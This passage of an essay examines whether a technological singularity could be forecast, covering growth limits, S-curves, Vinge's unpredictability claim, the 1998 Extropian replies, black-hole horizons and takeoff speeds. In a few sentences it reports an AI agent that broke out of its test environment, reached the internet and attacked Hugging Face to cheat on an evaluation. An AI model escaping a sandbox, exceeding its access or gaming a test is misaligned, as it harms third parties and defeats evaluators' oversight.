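A more serious problem is that a forecast of computing power doesn't determine how much matter will be turned into computers. The final amount of computing would take the entire Earth at 10²¹ operations per second per kilogram, but only 11 milligrams at Lloyd's limit. If engineers kept improving the efficiency of computronium, computing could in principle double another 99 times without using any more matter. So a forecaster can't date the end of the Earth from the curve alone. They must also know that efficiency will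 stop improving at a certain level while demand for computing keeps growing. A thought experiment can stipulate both and remain coherent, but much of the forecast then depends on these assumptions rather than on the smooth trend.

People would presumably also try to prevent the conversion if they had 78 years' notice that their planet was going to disappear. Modis argues that society regulates runaway trends by itself, and gives deadly car accidents, AIDS and overpopulation as examples. Von Foerster's doomsday equation failed because people chose to have fewer children. A forecast of the Earth's conversion can be correct only if people want the conversion or have lost the power to stop it, both of which are conceivable.

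### When the matter runs out

The supply of matter on Earth is limited, so by Modis's rule the growth would follow an S-curve. The simplest S-curve is the logistic, which grows at a rate proportional both to the size already reached and to the room still left. Let $t$ be the number of years after the date on which a yearly doubling would use up the Earth. The converted share on the logistic curve is then

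$$f(t) = \frac{1}{1 + 2^{-t}}$$

| Years from the forecast date | Exponential | S-curve |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0.098% | 0.098% |
| −5 | 3.1% | 3.0% |
| −3 | 12.5% | 11.1% |
| −1 | 50% | 33% |
| 0 | 100% | 50% |
| +3 | – | 89% |
| +5 | – | 97% |
| +10 | – | 99.9% |

The two curves are practically the same for almost the whole period. In 2104, the exponential reaches 100 percent of the planet's matter while the S-curve is only at 50 percent, but the S-curve reaches 97 percent five years later.

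The premise that the growth is smooth holds if computing follows the S-curve. If computing instead doubled every year until the Earth was used up, its growth rate would then drop suddenly to zero, and the graph would have a corner. An S-curve has no corner because the growth stops being exponential shortly before the end.

Modis argues instead that S-curves rule out a singularity. He reports that Kurzweil accepts that exponential trends eventually turn into S-curves but considers this irrelevant, because it will happen only after the singularity. Kurzweil's answer works in this example, because the S-curve falls visibly behind the exponential only in the last few years, long after the soil and the oceans have been turned into computers.

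The example also contradicts Modis's rule that a process below a tenth of its ceiling can't seriously affect society, since a tenth of the Earth is many times more than its whole crust. Modis anticipates this sort of complaint in *There Will Be No Singularity*. He writes that a few centimetres may seem unimaginably large to a cell in the root of a tree seedling, but that this is the wrong point of view, and believers in the singularity may share it. But people would have good reason to take the cell's point of view if the tree were growing out of the ground they lived on, even if 99.9 percent of the planet were still rock.

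His remark about successive S-curves is harder to answer. When one technology reaches its ceiling, another may take over, but Modis says growth is slow in between. Seventy-eight doublings would probably require many technologies in succession. If growth slowed at each transition, the trend would look like a staircase on a logarithmic chart, and extending a straight line from past points would give too early a date. The Earth could still end up as computronium, but nobody could have predicted the year that way.

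*Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity* argues against endless exponentials with the example of a nuclear bomb, whose chain reaction stops when it has either used up the fuel or blown it apart. The essay concludes that all real exponentials exhaust or disrupt themselves. That is true, but by the time this one does so the bomb has gone off. (The essay also ridicules Kurzweil by letting progress double in 14 years, then in 7, then in 3.5, until after about 27 years a doubling takes eight hours. Such growth isn't exponential. It is a finite-time blow-up, and would reach infinity after 28 years.)

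### Atoms and the speed of light

Exponential growth eventually runs out of matter even if nobody intends to turn a planet into computers. Hanson (2009), in *Limits to growth*, made this point about the world economy, assuming that it doubles roughly every fifteen years. At that rate, it would double 667 times in ten thousand years, growing by a factor of about 10²⁰⁰. Since the galaxy contains only about 10⁷⁰ atoms, Hanson calculates that each atom would have to support the equivalent of 10¹⁴⁰ people at today's standard of living (quoted in Center on Long-Term Risk, *The future of growth*).

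Holden Karnofsky, in *This Can't Go On* (2021), used a slower rate of 2 percent a year, at which the economy doubles every 35 years. After 8,200 years it would be 3 × 10⁷⁰ times its present size, and every atom in the galaxy would have to support several economies as large as today's. An economy that doubled every year would reach the same limit within about 250 years, and one that doubled every month would reach it within 20 years.

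Econlib (2009) called it strange that Hanson had become so pessimistic about growth, since he had earlier speculated that the economy might start doubling every few days. The two ideas are consistent, because faster doubling reaches the limit sooner. At one doubling every three days, the 667 doublings would take five and a half years.

Some of Karnofsky's readers objected that creativity can make life better without using more material, and he returned to the question in a second essay, *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"*. The objection has some force against a calculation about money, because a good novel uses no more paper than a bad one and no law of physics limits how much people may value an atom. But it doesn't apply to computing, because every operation takes energy. By Lloyd's limit, a computer with the mass of the Earth could perform at most 3 × 10⁷⁵ operations per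 second, which is 177 doublings above the level of January 2026. Annual doubling of computing on Earth must therefore end by 2203, whatever engineers invent. This date doesn't depend on any assumption about computronium.

Leaving the Earth would gain surprisingly little time. The other planets have about 450 times its mass, enough for nearly nine more doublings. The Sun has 333,000 times its mass, enough for eighteen. After that the machines would have to travel to other stars, and they can't go faster than light. In $t$ years they could reach at most the matter inside a sphere with a volume of

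$$\frac{4}{3}\pi (ct)^3$$

In 1998 Bostrom predicted that a superintelligence would colonize space in a sphere expanding at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If matter is spread evenly, the amount within reach grows with the cube of time, which is 3 percent a year after a century of expansion and 0.3 percent after a thousand years. An exponential with any fixed growth rate, however low, eventually overtakes this. If Bostrom was right, growth in the very long run will be cubic instead of exponential.

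Karnofsky sees three ways in which present economic growth could end: it could stagnate, speed up enormously until it hits its limits, or collapse in a catastrophe. He compares the world to an aircraft speeding down a runway with little runway left. No real quantity can keep doubling forever, so any exponential trend in the physical world must eventually go through at least one change of regime.

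That change could be undramatic. Computing might slow down in the 2040s because chips had become too expensive to improve, with the Earth still almost entirely intact. The argument from atoms is good evidence that exponential growth is temporary, but not that it will continue until the atoms run out.

### How exact the forecast could be

To predict the right year for an event 78 doublings away, the forecaster has to know the average doubling time to about one part in 78. If the doubling time is one year, the estimate must be off by less than five days. Nobody has measured the growth of computing that precisely. The estimates of seven and nine months give dates thirteen years apart.

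The record is also short. At one doubling every seven months, four years contain only about seven doublings, so a forecast based on them extends the trend to eleven times its observed length. Growth shows no sign of stopping, since Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the world's AI computing power tripled in 2025, but that adds fewer than two doublings to the record. If a forecaster in 2026 named 2104 and turned out to be right, it would be mostly luck and wouldn't show that the event was predictable.

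The forecast improves as the end gets closer. Ten years before it, only ten doublings remain, and a 5 percent error in the doubling time shifts the date by only six months. By then the forecaster could also measure the amount and efficiency of the computronium instead of assuming them. It is therefore plausible that somebody knows the date in advance during the last decade or two, but very doubtful during the seven decades before that. This is enough for the argument, which requires only that the event not be a surprise when it comes.

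### Whether it deserves the name

Someone could accept the whole forecast and still call the event a catastrophe or a transformation instead of a singularity. If astronomers discovered a large asteroid and calculated decades ahead the day it would hit the Earth and kill everyone, the human world would also end on a known date, but nobody would call the impact a singularity.

Unlike the asteroid, the conversion of the Earth would result from growing technology. But the story doesn't specify what the converted matter would compute. If it only calculated digits of pi, "catastrophe" would be a better word than "singularity". If it ran a superintelligence, the event would be very close to what Good and Vinge had in mind, and it would satisfy two of Bostrom's three claims, extremely fast development and superintelligence. The argument's last premise is convincing only if we assume that the matter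 would run a superintelligence.

A critic can still reject the conclusion by defining a singularity as an event whose date must come as a surprise. But Vinge and Kurzweil, who did the most to popularize the term, both published dates for the singularity, so this definition would imply that they misunderstood it.

Making a jump part of the definition also has an odd result. If machines converted the planet in an instant, that would be a singularity, but if they converted half of it in a year, it wouldn't be, even though people would have about as little chance to adapt. The speed of the conversion does matter. If the doubling time were a thousand years instead of one, the conversion would take 78,000 years, and about 24,000 of those would remain when the machines had used as much matter as there is in the topsoil. People would have plenty of time to move away, and "singularity" would seem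 an exaggeration. Yet the curve would be the same exponential with the time axis stretched.

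## What becomes unpredictable, and to whom

"Unpredictable" can mean several things. For example, a forecaster could know the year in which machines will finish turning the Earth into computronium and still have no idea what they will compute. Chess helps separate these meanings because a machine beat the world champion in 1997 and people have had decades of experience with the result.

### Five things to predict

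| What someone predicts | Example from chess | What the forecaster needs |
|---|---|---|
| The level of a trend | A program's rating in ten years | A steady record of past ratings |
| The date of a crossing | The year in which programs overtake the champion | The trend and the champion's rating |
| The outcome of a contest | The winner of a match | The gap in strength, and the knowledge that both sides want to win |
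| The particular moves | The program's 23rd move | Roughly the program's own strength |
| What the result is like to live in | How professional players feel about their work afterwards | Some acquaintance with a life that nobody has led yet |

Extrapolating a smooth trend gives the level at a future date. It also gives the date when the trend will reach a threshold, once somebody has measured that threshold. Suppose a chess program has a rating of 2,400, the champion has 2,800, and the program gains 40 points a year. It draws level in ten years. If the true gain is 35 or 45 points a year, the date shifts by only a little over a year. After IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, Levy (1997) reviewed two decades of forecasts to see who had been nearly right. He compared them with two extrapolations, one based on how many positions programs examined per second and the other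 on their yearly gain in playing strength.

The trend gives forecasters only part of what they need to predict the outcome. A gap in ratings gives the odds of winning only when both players are trying to win. The trend gives no information about the moves or life afterwards.

### The stronger player's win

Someone who can't foresee a brilliant player's moves can still expect that player to win. In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2008) imagines Kasparov playing an ordinary grandmaster, Mr. G. Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell the two apart. He would guess the same next move for either, the best one he could find, but he still expects Kasparov to win.

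His other example is a friend who drives him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He can't predict a single turn, but he is sure they will arrive. He would be just as sure if the friend lived in another part of the city and took a completely different route.

The outcome of a contest becomes easier to predict as the contest gets longer, even though the full sequence of moves becomes harder to predict. A spectator who has a 50 percent chance of guessing each of the stronger player's moves has about one chance in a trillion of guessing forty in a row. But if we ignore draws, a player with a 200-point rating advantage can expect to win 76 percent of single games and 97 percent of eleven-game matches.

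Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* uses an imaginary chess player called RandomBlue to show that forecasting a player's next move and forecasting the result of the game rest on different knowledge. Each turn, a spectator writes down a probability for every move Deep Blue might make, and RandomBlue picks its move at random using those probabilities. The spectator's forecast of the next move is therefore the same for both players, but Deep Blue would easily beat the spectator, while RandomBlue would be much easier to beat. An unexpected move by Deep Blue is bad news for its opponent, because Deep Blue has probably found something the opponent missed, whereas an unexpected move by RandomBlue is probably just a poor one. To forecast the result, the spectator has to know that Deep Blue picks its moves in order to win, and the probabilities for single moves don't include that.

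One reader of Yudkowsky's essay saw nothing strange in this. Anyone can predict the temperature of a room with a thermostat set to 20 degrees, but not when the heating will switch on, because that depends on the weather and how many people are in the room. The reader is right. The thermostat also makes the room's temperature more predictable than the street's, and a powerful mind with a known goal could likewise make parts of the future more predictable than they are now.

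But chess is a favourable example, because everybody knows what the players want and the rules exclude any move that would affect someone outside the game. In July 2026 an agent running on two OpenAI models broke out of its test environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on an evaluation. Brian Jackson, an analyst interviewed in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), pointed out that the models were still trying to complete a task that people had given them. Somebody who knew the task could have predicted that the models would pursue a high score, but the moves they made to get it mattered much more to Hugging Face than the score did.

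### A proof that nobody could have outlined

Mathematics comes closer to chess, since the goal is clear and a step in a proof harms nobody. In 1979 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant compared two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers. For a table with rows $a, b$ and $c, d$, the determinant is $ad - bc$ and the permanent is $ad + bc$. In larger tables they also differ only in their plus and minus signs. Multiplying out either one for a table with 20 rows takes about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ products, but a shortcut gives the determinant in roughly 2,700 multiplications. Valiant conjectured that the permanent has no such shortcut. More exactly, he conjectured that no fixed power of the number of rows limits how many steps it takes to compute the permanent using only additions and multiplications. Computer scientists write this as VP ≠ VNP.

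On November 24, 2026, Beijing time, Anthropic published a proof written by its model Claude, and OpenAI published its own 3 hours and 47 minutes later. 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026), a Chinese account of that morning, describes Anthropic's paper as 70 pages long, with no human author and 73,000 lines of accompanying code for the proof checker Lean.

Valiant predicted that VP≠VNP 47 years before the two proofs were announced, but nobody predicted the steps, because doing so would have meant having a proof. Tom Gur, a Cambridge researcher, said that the work went far beyond the techniques mathematicians had before (张, 2026, *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*). The two proofs share some ideas but differ at key points.

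Fortune (2026) had reported in July that AI results on unsolved problems were accumulating quickly, so a forecaster might well have expected AI to solve more famous problems. But no trend gave the date, because a chart of AI's progress can't show how hard a particular problem is.

The proof also shows that people may still be able to check a step nobody could predict. Lean verifies each inference mechanically, but a person must still read the definitions and the statement of the theorem to check that they mean what mathematicians intend. This is far easier than finding the proof, though it gives little insight into why the theorem is true.

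### Vinge's wall

Vinge encountered the problem when he tried to write a story about a human with amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell replied, in a letter that Arbital quotes, "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge generalized from this experience in his 1993 essay. He wrote that writers of technically careful science fiction had once been able to place the unknowable millions of years ahead, but that their most diligent extrapolations now reached it in the near future. He described this limit as an opaque wall across the future.

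The writers' difficulty shows how a predictable trend can lead to something unpredictable. A chart of chip prices drawn in 1995 was a decent guide to prices in 2005, but it didn't predict search engines or online dating. To predict those, people had to imagine what people like themselves would do with cheap computers. If minds far better than the forecaster's make the decisions, the forecaster can no longer predict them by imagining being in their place, though the chart may remain accurate. A curve can therefore give a correct value for 2046 even if nobody has much idea what the world will be like then.

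Vinge thought the difference would be profound for two reasons. First, he distinguished a mind that merely runs faster than a person's, which he called weakly superhuman, from one that is better in kind. He suggested that a dog's mind running at very high speed might live a thousand years without a single human insight. Second, he expected superhuman minds to exchange thoughts far faster than speech allows, and to copy and merge parts of themselves. People's ideas of the self, and even of good and evil, assume separate minds that stay much the same, so he thought these ideas wouldn't fit the new era.

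Vinge's example of a dog's mind running at high speed shows that speed doesn't guarantee insight, but not that superhuman minds would be as far beyond people as people are beyond dogs. His claim that people can't foresee what follows the singularity depends on that comparison. His point about merging minds is more persuasive, but it mostly concerns what life would be like. Neither argument affects forecasts of trends or dates, and the same essay gives a date for the singularity.

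By September 1998 Vinge was defending only his narrower claim, that progress would become "qualitatively less understandable". In *Singularity*, a message to the mailing list of the Extropians, a group of technological optimists, Vinge (1998) added that this left the form of the posthuman world entirely open. He enjoyed speculating about it, though he usually admitted first that he had no business doing so. He thought the most likely possibility was a very abrupt takeoff through finely distributed computer systems. The next most likely was that there would be no singularity because software had become too complex for people to manage.

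A scenario in Vinge's replies to his critics helps explain the change. A superhuman being might have a conscious mind no deeper than a person's but extraordinarily good intuition, supplied by vast unconscious machinery. People could presumably talk to such a being and follow its decisions in outline without seeing how it reached them.

The narrower claim is much more credible than the claim of a wall, but it rules out less. Quantum mechanics is harder to understand than the steam engine, yet physicists came to understand it without superhuman help. The narrower claim therefore depends on the meaning of "qualitatively", which Vinge illustrated with analogies but never defined.

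### The replies of 1998

Vinge was answering comments that Hanson had collected. Hanson reports in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that he invited 34 people to comment and 13 did, and that anyone could then join a two-week debate on the Extropians' list. Vinge's claim of unknowability drew more criticism than any of his other claims.

Bostrom objected that if people could know nothing about the world after the singularity, they would have no reason to try to make it go well, because they couldn't anticipate the effects of their actions. This doesn't refute the claim, since a discouraging claim may be true, but it does show that nobody can consistently hold the claim and also try to steer events. Vinge was trying to do both. His 1993 essay compares the singularity to an avalanche that people start and whose initial conditions they can choose, though he admitted that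 the right nudge might not be clear.

Bostrom also predicted that a superintelligence would spread through space, and that competing agents, if there were several, would partly follow the rules of economic rationality. He proposed that the future has "tracks", because a superintelligence will gradually arrange the matter within its reach to realise its values. If its makers make no serious mistake, it will share their values, so a forecaster could list the values that influential people are likely to hold and work out what future each would lead to.

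Like the drive to the airport, this prediction succeeds if the forecaster knows the goal, but the goal is very hard to know. Bostrom allowed that a mistake could produce a superintelligence devoted to park benches. Even if the forecaster knew the right value, he said, it might be hard to calculate which arrangement of matter would best realise it, and people might have no intuitive grasp of what living there would be like. His prediction about expansion is more reliable, because many different goals would give a superintelligence reason to acquire more matter and energy, although one that wanted only to be left alone would be an exception.

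Hanson argued that our view of the future "fades into a fog of possibilities, as usual" rather than ending at a wall. In his account, goldfish fail to understand people because goldfish seem incapable of any abstract thought, whereas people can think abstractly and already have sciences of the mind that apply to minds unlike their own. Groups of people also understand things that no single member does. He is convincing about general principles, but it is less clear that these would be enough to predict what such minds would do, since people who know the rules of chess and how Deep Blue searches still can't predict its moves.

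Hanson had made a more exact argument two months earlier, in reply to another list member who said that a forecast about 2098 made in 1998 would be no better than one made in 1898. He replied that a forecaster doesn't have to rule anything out with certainty, only to give a higher probability to what turns out to be true. He listed six quantities to try this on, including how many descendants a person would have in 2098, how long they would live and how much each would weigh.

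Suppose a forecaster in 1898 gave a 1 percent chance to a typical lifespan above 120 years in 2098, and a forecaster in 1998 gave it 10 percent. If people in 2098 do typically live that long, the later forecast was ten times better, though it was also vaguer. This is a good answer to the claim that nothing can be known, but improving on an earlier forecast is a weak standard, because the new forecast can still be too vague to act on.

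After Vinge adopted his milder wording, Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, objected to little except the timing. Hanson wrote that most thoughtful people would accept that descendants who went on improving their technology for a billion years might become very hard to imagine. Vinge expected the same within a few decades, with most of the change taking only a few years. Hanson thought Vinge had given no real analysis of that timing.

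Michael Nielsen, a physicist who works on quantum computing, began by defining a future as "predictable" if a forecaster can assign different probabilities to different outcomes, even without certainty. People reasonably did this before the 1996 American presidential election. For a world run by superhuman machines, he proposed starting with what the machines couldn't do. As far as anyone can tell, they couldn't send signals faster than light. They couldn't build a device that copies unknown quantum states, which physicists proved impossible in 1982 using principles known since the 1920s. Mathematicians have also proved that no efficient method exists for solving some problems on an ordinary computer.

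These limits are the most reliable predictions in the debate, because they hold for minds of any kind. Nielsen complained in 1998 that researchers had settled almost none of the important questions about the limits of computation. The 2026 proofs, which machines produced, settle a closely related question by showing that no quick method using only additions and multiplications can compute large permanents. But Nielsen admitted that such constraints may not be the interesting ones, and he wasn't sure that anybody could say much about politics or economics. Knowing the limit on permanents doesn't help people make practical decisions, such as where to live.

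Hal Finney, a programmer on the list, questioned the comparison between people and insects. A butterfly doesn't understand humans, but its behaviour reflects a rough model of the world in which large animals are possible threats. Some people do try to catch butterflies, so the model works. Lice and cockroaches have benefited even more from living alongside humans. Finney concluded that people might likewise predict superhuman minds at the level of detail they care about, without coming close to understanding those minds.

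He shows that crude predictions can hold despite an enormous gap in intelligence. However, the butterfly cannot represent a plan to build houses on its meadow. It can be right about every human it meets until construction begins, so success at predicting things one has concepts for is poor evidence that one can predict things outside those concepts.

### Unpredictable to whom

Bostrom objected in 1997 that a singularity defined by failed prediction wouldn't occur for anyone able to predict past it, which makes the singularity depend on the observer. Alexander Chislenko, another of Hanson's commentators, developed the same idea. He wrote that every prediction involves an observer who estimates certain quantities a certain time ahead. Hardly anyone has a useful model of how technology and society interact, he argued, so most people have already reached the point where they can't predict the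 system. He preferred the name "Concept Horizon" because it implies an observer, many possible points of entry and a position that keeps moving.

The horizon at sea behaves in this way. For an observer whose eyes are at height $h$ on a planet of radius $R$, it lies at a distance of about

$$d = \sqrt{2Rh}$$

The horizon is 4.7 kilometres away for somebody standing on a beach and 36 kilometres away from the top of a 100-metre tower. A ship that sails away can vanish for the person on the beach while the person on the tower still sees it, and nothing happens on board at either distance. The horizon's position follows from the observer's height and the curve of the Earth, so it isn't an illusion, but asking when the ship crossed it only makes sense for a particular observer.

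An advance in AI can be predictable to one expert and not to another. Ernest Davis, an AI expert at New York University, bet the computer scientist Scott Aaronson $100 that no AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by December 4, 2026. Aaronson accepted the bet, which he considered extremely safe, and won it with more than a year to spare.

On September 19, 1998, Vinge agreed that someone who became superhuman would more properly regard the singularity as a horizon. He kept the word "singularity" partly because "horizon" suggests that the same observer exists before and after. An embryo becomes a child, he said, but the change is so large that it would be odd to describe the child's life as beyond the embryo's horizon. If people changed that much, there might be no fact about what *they* had failed to foresee.

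This limits what we can conclude from unpredictability being relative to the observer, but Bostrom's point still holds for everybody who doesn't change. They will reach the limits of their foresight at different times and in different respects. Since there is no single date on which the future becomes unpredictable, Vinge's window of 2005 to 2030 can date the creation of superhuman intelligence but not the start of unpredictability.

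### The view from inside

Kelly thinks people don't notice a great transition from inside it. In his essay on The Technium, he supports this view by imagining cavemen around a fire 100,000 years ago. One announces excitedly that they are talking, using words. The others don't know what he means and suspect he has been drinking. Kelly says this scene could never have happened, because a change to a new level of organisation becomes visible only from the new level.

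Kelly's comparison with the origin of language is plausible because language presumably developed over so many generations that no caveman could remember a time before it. After a twenty-year transition, however, most adults would remember the time before it. Kelly also compares the transition to waking from a dream, an idea he owes to the investor Esther Dyson, but people usually notice that they have woken within seconds. His argument works for slow transitions and gets weaker as they speed up.

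Altman argued instead in *The Gentle Singularity* (2025) that people notice the changes but get used to them. He wrote that "we are past the event horizon", yet things were so far much less weird than one would expect. In his account, each wonder becomes routine and then the least that people will accept. He wrote that progress is still "one smooth curve", and he expected that the change, though it looks hard to take in from a distance, would feel "impressive but manageable" to live through.

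Events since then fit Altman's description better than Kelly's. Altman predicted that 2026 would probably bring systems able to produce new insights, and it did. When an AI result on the Jacobian conjecture, an old problem about polynomials, came out in July 2026, the London mathematician Kevin Buzzard told Fortune that it was a big day, and by lunch his colleagues were talking of nothing else. In *Enough with all the world-historic milestones*, Aaronson listed AI results in his own field and was most excited by a modest bound on the permanent. The title suggests that he was noticing every milestone but also tiring of them.

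Even if people get used to each change, they may not be able to manage all of them. Suppose a society needs three years to adjust to a major new technology. If one arrives every ten years, the society is usually adjusting to none. If one arrives every year, it is adjusting to three at any time, and if one arrives every month, to 36. The curve could be smooth throughout. Altman himself raised the possibility of doing a decade of research in a month, but his essay doesn't explain why life would remain manageable at that speed.

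People can also notice a change without recognising it as the singularity. After the attack on Hugging Face, Elon Musk joined Altman in declaring that the singularity had arrived. Jackson disagreed, Quiroz-Gutierrez reports, because the AI hadn't set its own goals or sustained itself, and OpenAI had been able to shut it down. All three knew about the incident but disagreed about what the word requires, and more observation wouldn't have settled that. Vinge had allowed for something similar in 1998, when he listed a singularity that "is not recognizable" among the possibilities.

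### Horizons and singularities in black holes

Altman's "event horizon", like much of the vocabulary of this debate, comes from black hole physics. An event horizon is the boundary of a region from which nothing, including light, can escape. The singularity lies inside that region, where, according to general relativity, the curvature of space and time becomes infinite and the theory stops working. Kelly's essay conflates the two. Kurzweil, who uses the horizon as his metaphor, distinguished them in his reply and added that people can reason about what lies beyond the horizon even though they can't see it.

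For a large black hole, the crossing itself is uneventful. The horizon of a black hole with mass $M$ lies at the radius $r = 2GM/c^2$, where $G$ is the gravitational constant and $c$ is the speed of light. Somebody in free fall feels no weight, only the difference between the pull on their feet and the pull on their head. For a person of height $L$ at the horizon, that difference is about

$$\frac{2GML}{r^3} = \frac{c^6 L}{4G^2M^2}$$

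so it shrinks with the square of the mass. At the horizon of a black hole ten times as heavy as the Sun, it is some 20 million times the Earth's gravity and would kill anyone long before they arrived. The black hole at the centre of the galaxy M87 is 6.5 billion times as heavy as the Sun, and there it is about a twenty-billionth of the Earth's gravity. Someone who fell in from far away would feel nothing at the horizon and would reach the singularity about twelve hours later. No rocket could save them after the crossing, so the horizon is a perfect example of a point of no return that a traveller passes smoothly.

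The traveller couldn't detect the horizon even with instruments, because whether light will ever escape from a place depends on what happens later as well as on what is there now. If a heavy enough shell of matter is going to collapse around a spaceship, the horizon can already have passed the ship while the space around it is still ordinary. Similarly, if Altman meant strictly that the world is past the event horizon, he could establish it only by knowing that nobody will be able to turn back, and how strange life feels today is hardly evidence about that.

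As support for an opaque wall, the comparison fails. An event horizon blocks signals, but it doesn't block prediction. A physicist who stays outside can use general relativity to calculate what happens to the traveller for almost the whole twelve hours, without ever receiving a report. The theory gives out at the singularity, long after the traveller has passed the point of no return. (The comparison also puts most people in the wrong place. Nobody gets to watch history from a safe distance, so humanity is in the position of the traveller.)

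### Unpredictability without a singularity

Weather forecasters lose their foresight regularly. Suppose that the error in a forecast doubles every two days, and that it starts at 1 percent of the size at which the forecast becomes useless. The forecast then lasts for

$$2 \log_2 100 \approx 13 \text{ days}$$

Because the forecast error grows exponentially, halving the initial error extends the forecast by only two days. The forecast reaches its limit on day 13, although the error curve has no break there and the weather that day is nothing special. Forecasters can still be sure that July in Chicago will be warmer than January, so the general level stays predictable even when the details are not. Nobody calls day 13 a singularity, so a loss of predictability is not sufficient for one.

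Whether a singularity requires unpredictability depends on what people lose the ability to predict. In the computronium case, somebody could know the trend, the date and the outcome, so a singularity doesn't require losing any of those. But if people could predict everything a superintelligence would do, they would be as good at choosing actions as it was, and it wouldn't be a superintelligence. Arbital allows an exception for very simple, closed problems such as noughts and crosses, where people already know the best play. Any singularity that involves superintelligence will therefore include actions that people can't foresee, and probably ways of life that they can't imagine.

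But this unpredictability follows from the superintelligence and isn't a separate requirement. It is also very common on a small scale. Even a cheap chess program makes moves its owner can't predict, and most parents would say they had no idea beforehand what having a child would be like.

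## Whether crossing the threshold must break the trend

Even if nobody can foresee what a superintelligence will do, technology might keep advancing at its old pace after one arrives. Moravec and Kurzweil disagreed about this in *Singularity Math Trialogue* (2003), a published part of their correspondence with Vinge. Moravec argued that the curves people extrapolate reflect the pace of human researchers, so those curves will become obsolete once AI drives its own progress. Kurzweil thought the same curves would continue because of machine intelligence.

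Such machines could make a large difference even on Kurzweil's view, because a steady trend can hide large changes in whatever keeps it going. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, calculates that doubling the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. The trend held only because the research effort grew by about 7 percent a year. If 100,000 people did this research now and their number kept growing at that rate, the industry would need more than 8 billion researchers after 167 years, roughly the number of people alive today.

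Long before then, progress would have to slow down unless machines took over some of the research. On Kurzweil's view, therefore, the line on a logarithmic chart stays straight only if machines cross the threshold of being able to do research, though nothing on the chart marks the crossing.

Moravec replies that nothing would hold machines to the old pace. In his equations, the smooth exponential becomes a curve that goes to infinity at a finite date as soon as computers do the research. For the trend to stay exponential, the machines' contribution would have to grow just fast enough to offset the rising difficulty of the work, which would be a coincidence. This is less surprising when companies set the pace, since a chip maker can hire only as many researchers as it needs to meet its schedule. But companies racing one another would be less likely to hold back machines that could beat the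 schedule.

### A surge instead of a singularity

Max More raised a different doubt in 1998, in one of the comments Hanson collected on Vinge's essay. He expected "a Surge, not a Singularity", because he thought that even if superintelligence appeared in a jump, its effects on the world would be continuous. A superintelligence would need money, experiments, factories and the cooperation of slower people and companies, so it would mostly have to work at their speed. He pointed out that businesses had used computers for decades before their productivity clearly improved, because they first had to reorganise around the computers.

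Even an infinite increase in thinking speed can have a modest effect. If developing a drug takes two years of thinking and eight years of trials, an infinitely fast thinker would cut the total from ten years to eight, so drugs would arrive only 25 percent faster.

Gradual change can also have sudden effects, as when a steadily rising river tops its levee. Machine ability could improve smoothly and still change society abruptly, so an abrupt change in society wouldn't prove that machine ability had jumped.

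More also doubted that human-level AI would quickly lead to anything much smarter. He argued that human-level intelligence already exists in humans, and cognitive scientists haven't managed to raise it. He accepted that millions of very fast artificial researchers working together would bring impressively swift improvements, but not a radical break.

Millions of AI researchers is now a plausible number. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10¹³ tokens a day. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. In one set of tests, AI models used about 500,000 tokens on research tasks lasting up to eight hours. Dividing the two gives 20 million researcher-days of work every day, or between 2 million and 200 million if the estimate could be off by a factor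 of ten either way. This assumes that AI systems as good as top researchers would need no more computing power than present ones, which may be too optimistic.

More's argument is strongest for drugs, buildings and other things that depend on slow physical work. It is weaker for AI software, because a lab can use an improved system to develop the next one almost immediately. AI research, which an intelligence explosion depends on, is therefore the likely exception to More's surge. Even if he is right about everything else, a surge could be continuous and still be arbitrarily large.

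### Hard and soft takeoff

Writers on AI call the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence a takeoff, which is hard if it is abrupt and soft if it is gradual. Vinge used both terms in 1998, and others have used "soft" for takeoffs lasting anywhere from a few years to a century.

Christiano proposed a more precise test in *Takeoff speeds* (2018), using world output, the total value of everything people produce. A takeoff is slow if output doubles over a full four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. The world economy now grows by about 3 percent a year, which doubles it in about 23 years. Doubling in four years would require growth of 19 percent a year, far above any rate in the historical record.

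Christiano expected a slow takeoff because somebody will probably build a slightly worse system before anybody builds an extremely capable one, and the worse system will already speed things up. He argued that AI would transform the economy sooner in a slow takeoff, because the effects would begin before superintelligence arrived. The argument is weaker if research has a critical point, as a nuclear reactor does.

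Growth that reaches infinity at a finite date can still count as a slow takeoff under Christiano's test. In Moravec's hyperbola, a quantity doubles each time the remaining time halves. If that quantity were world output, it would double between eight and four years before the final date, again between four and two years before it, and again between two years and one year before it. The four-year doubling would end two years before the one-year doubling began, so the takeoff would count as slow, even though output would become infinite only four years after the four-year doubling ended.

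The test helps show whether the world would get a warning, but not how comfortable that warning would be. It may also miss the important events. Kokotajlo argued that the point of no return would come before any rise in economic growth.

### Faster exponentials in the economic past

A trend can break without becoming permanently superexponential. In *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), Hanson fitted estimates of world output over two million years with three periods of exponential growth, which he called modes.

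| Mode | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years |
| Farming | 909 years |
| Industry | 6.3 years |

(The world economy has never doubled in 6.3 years. In Hanson's model it is still a mixture of farming and industry, and 6.3 years is the pace it is moving towards.)

The farming economy grew about 250 times as fast as the hunting economy, and the industrial economy about 140 times as fast as the farming economy. If another mode sped up growth by a similar factor, the economy would double every 9 to 16 days. Hanson thought the pattern only weakly suggested this. Two transitions are very little evidence, and estimates of Stone Age output are extremely rough.

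The model is more useful as an example of how a trend can change. In the model's simplest form, total output is the sum of an old exponential and a new, faster one that starts very small. This sum has no jumps or corners. If the two exponentials have the doubling times of farming and industry, the faster one takes about 84 years to grow from 1 percent of the total to 99 percent, and the growth rate rises smoothly throughout. Extending the old trend would give a badly wrong forecast after a century, even though no year was very different from the one before.

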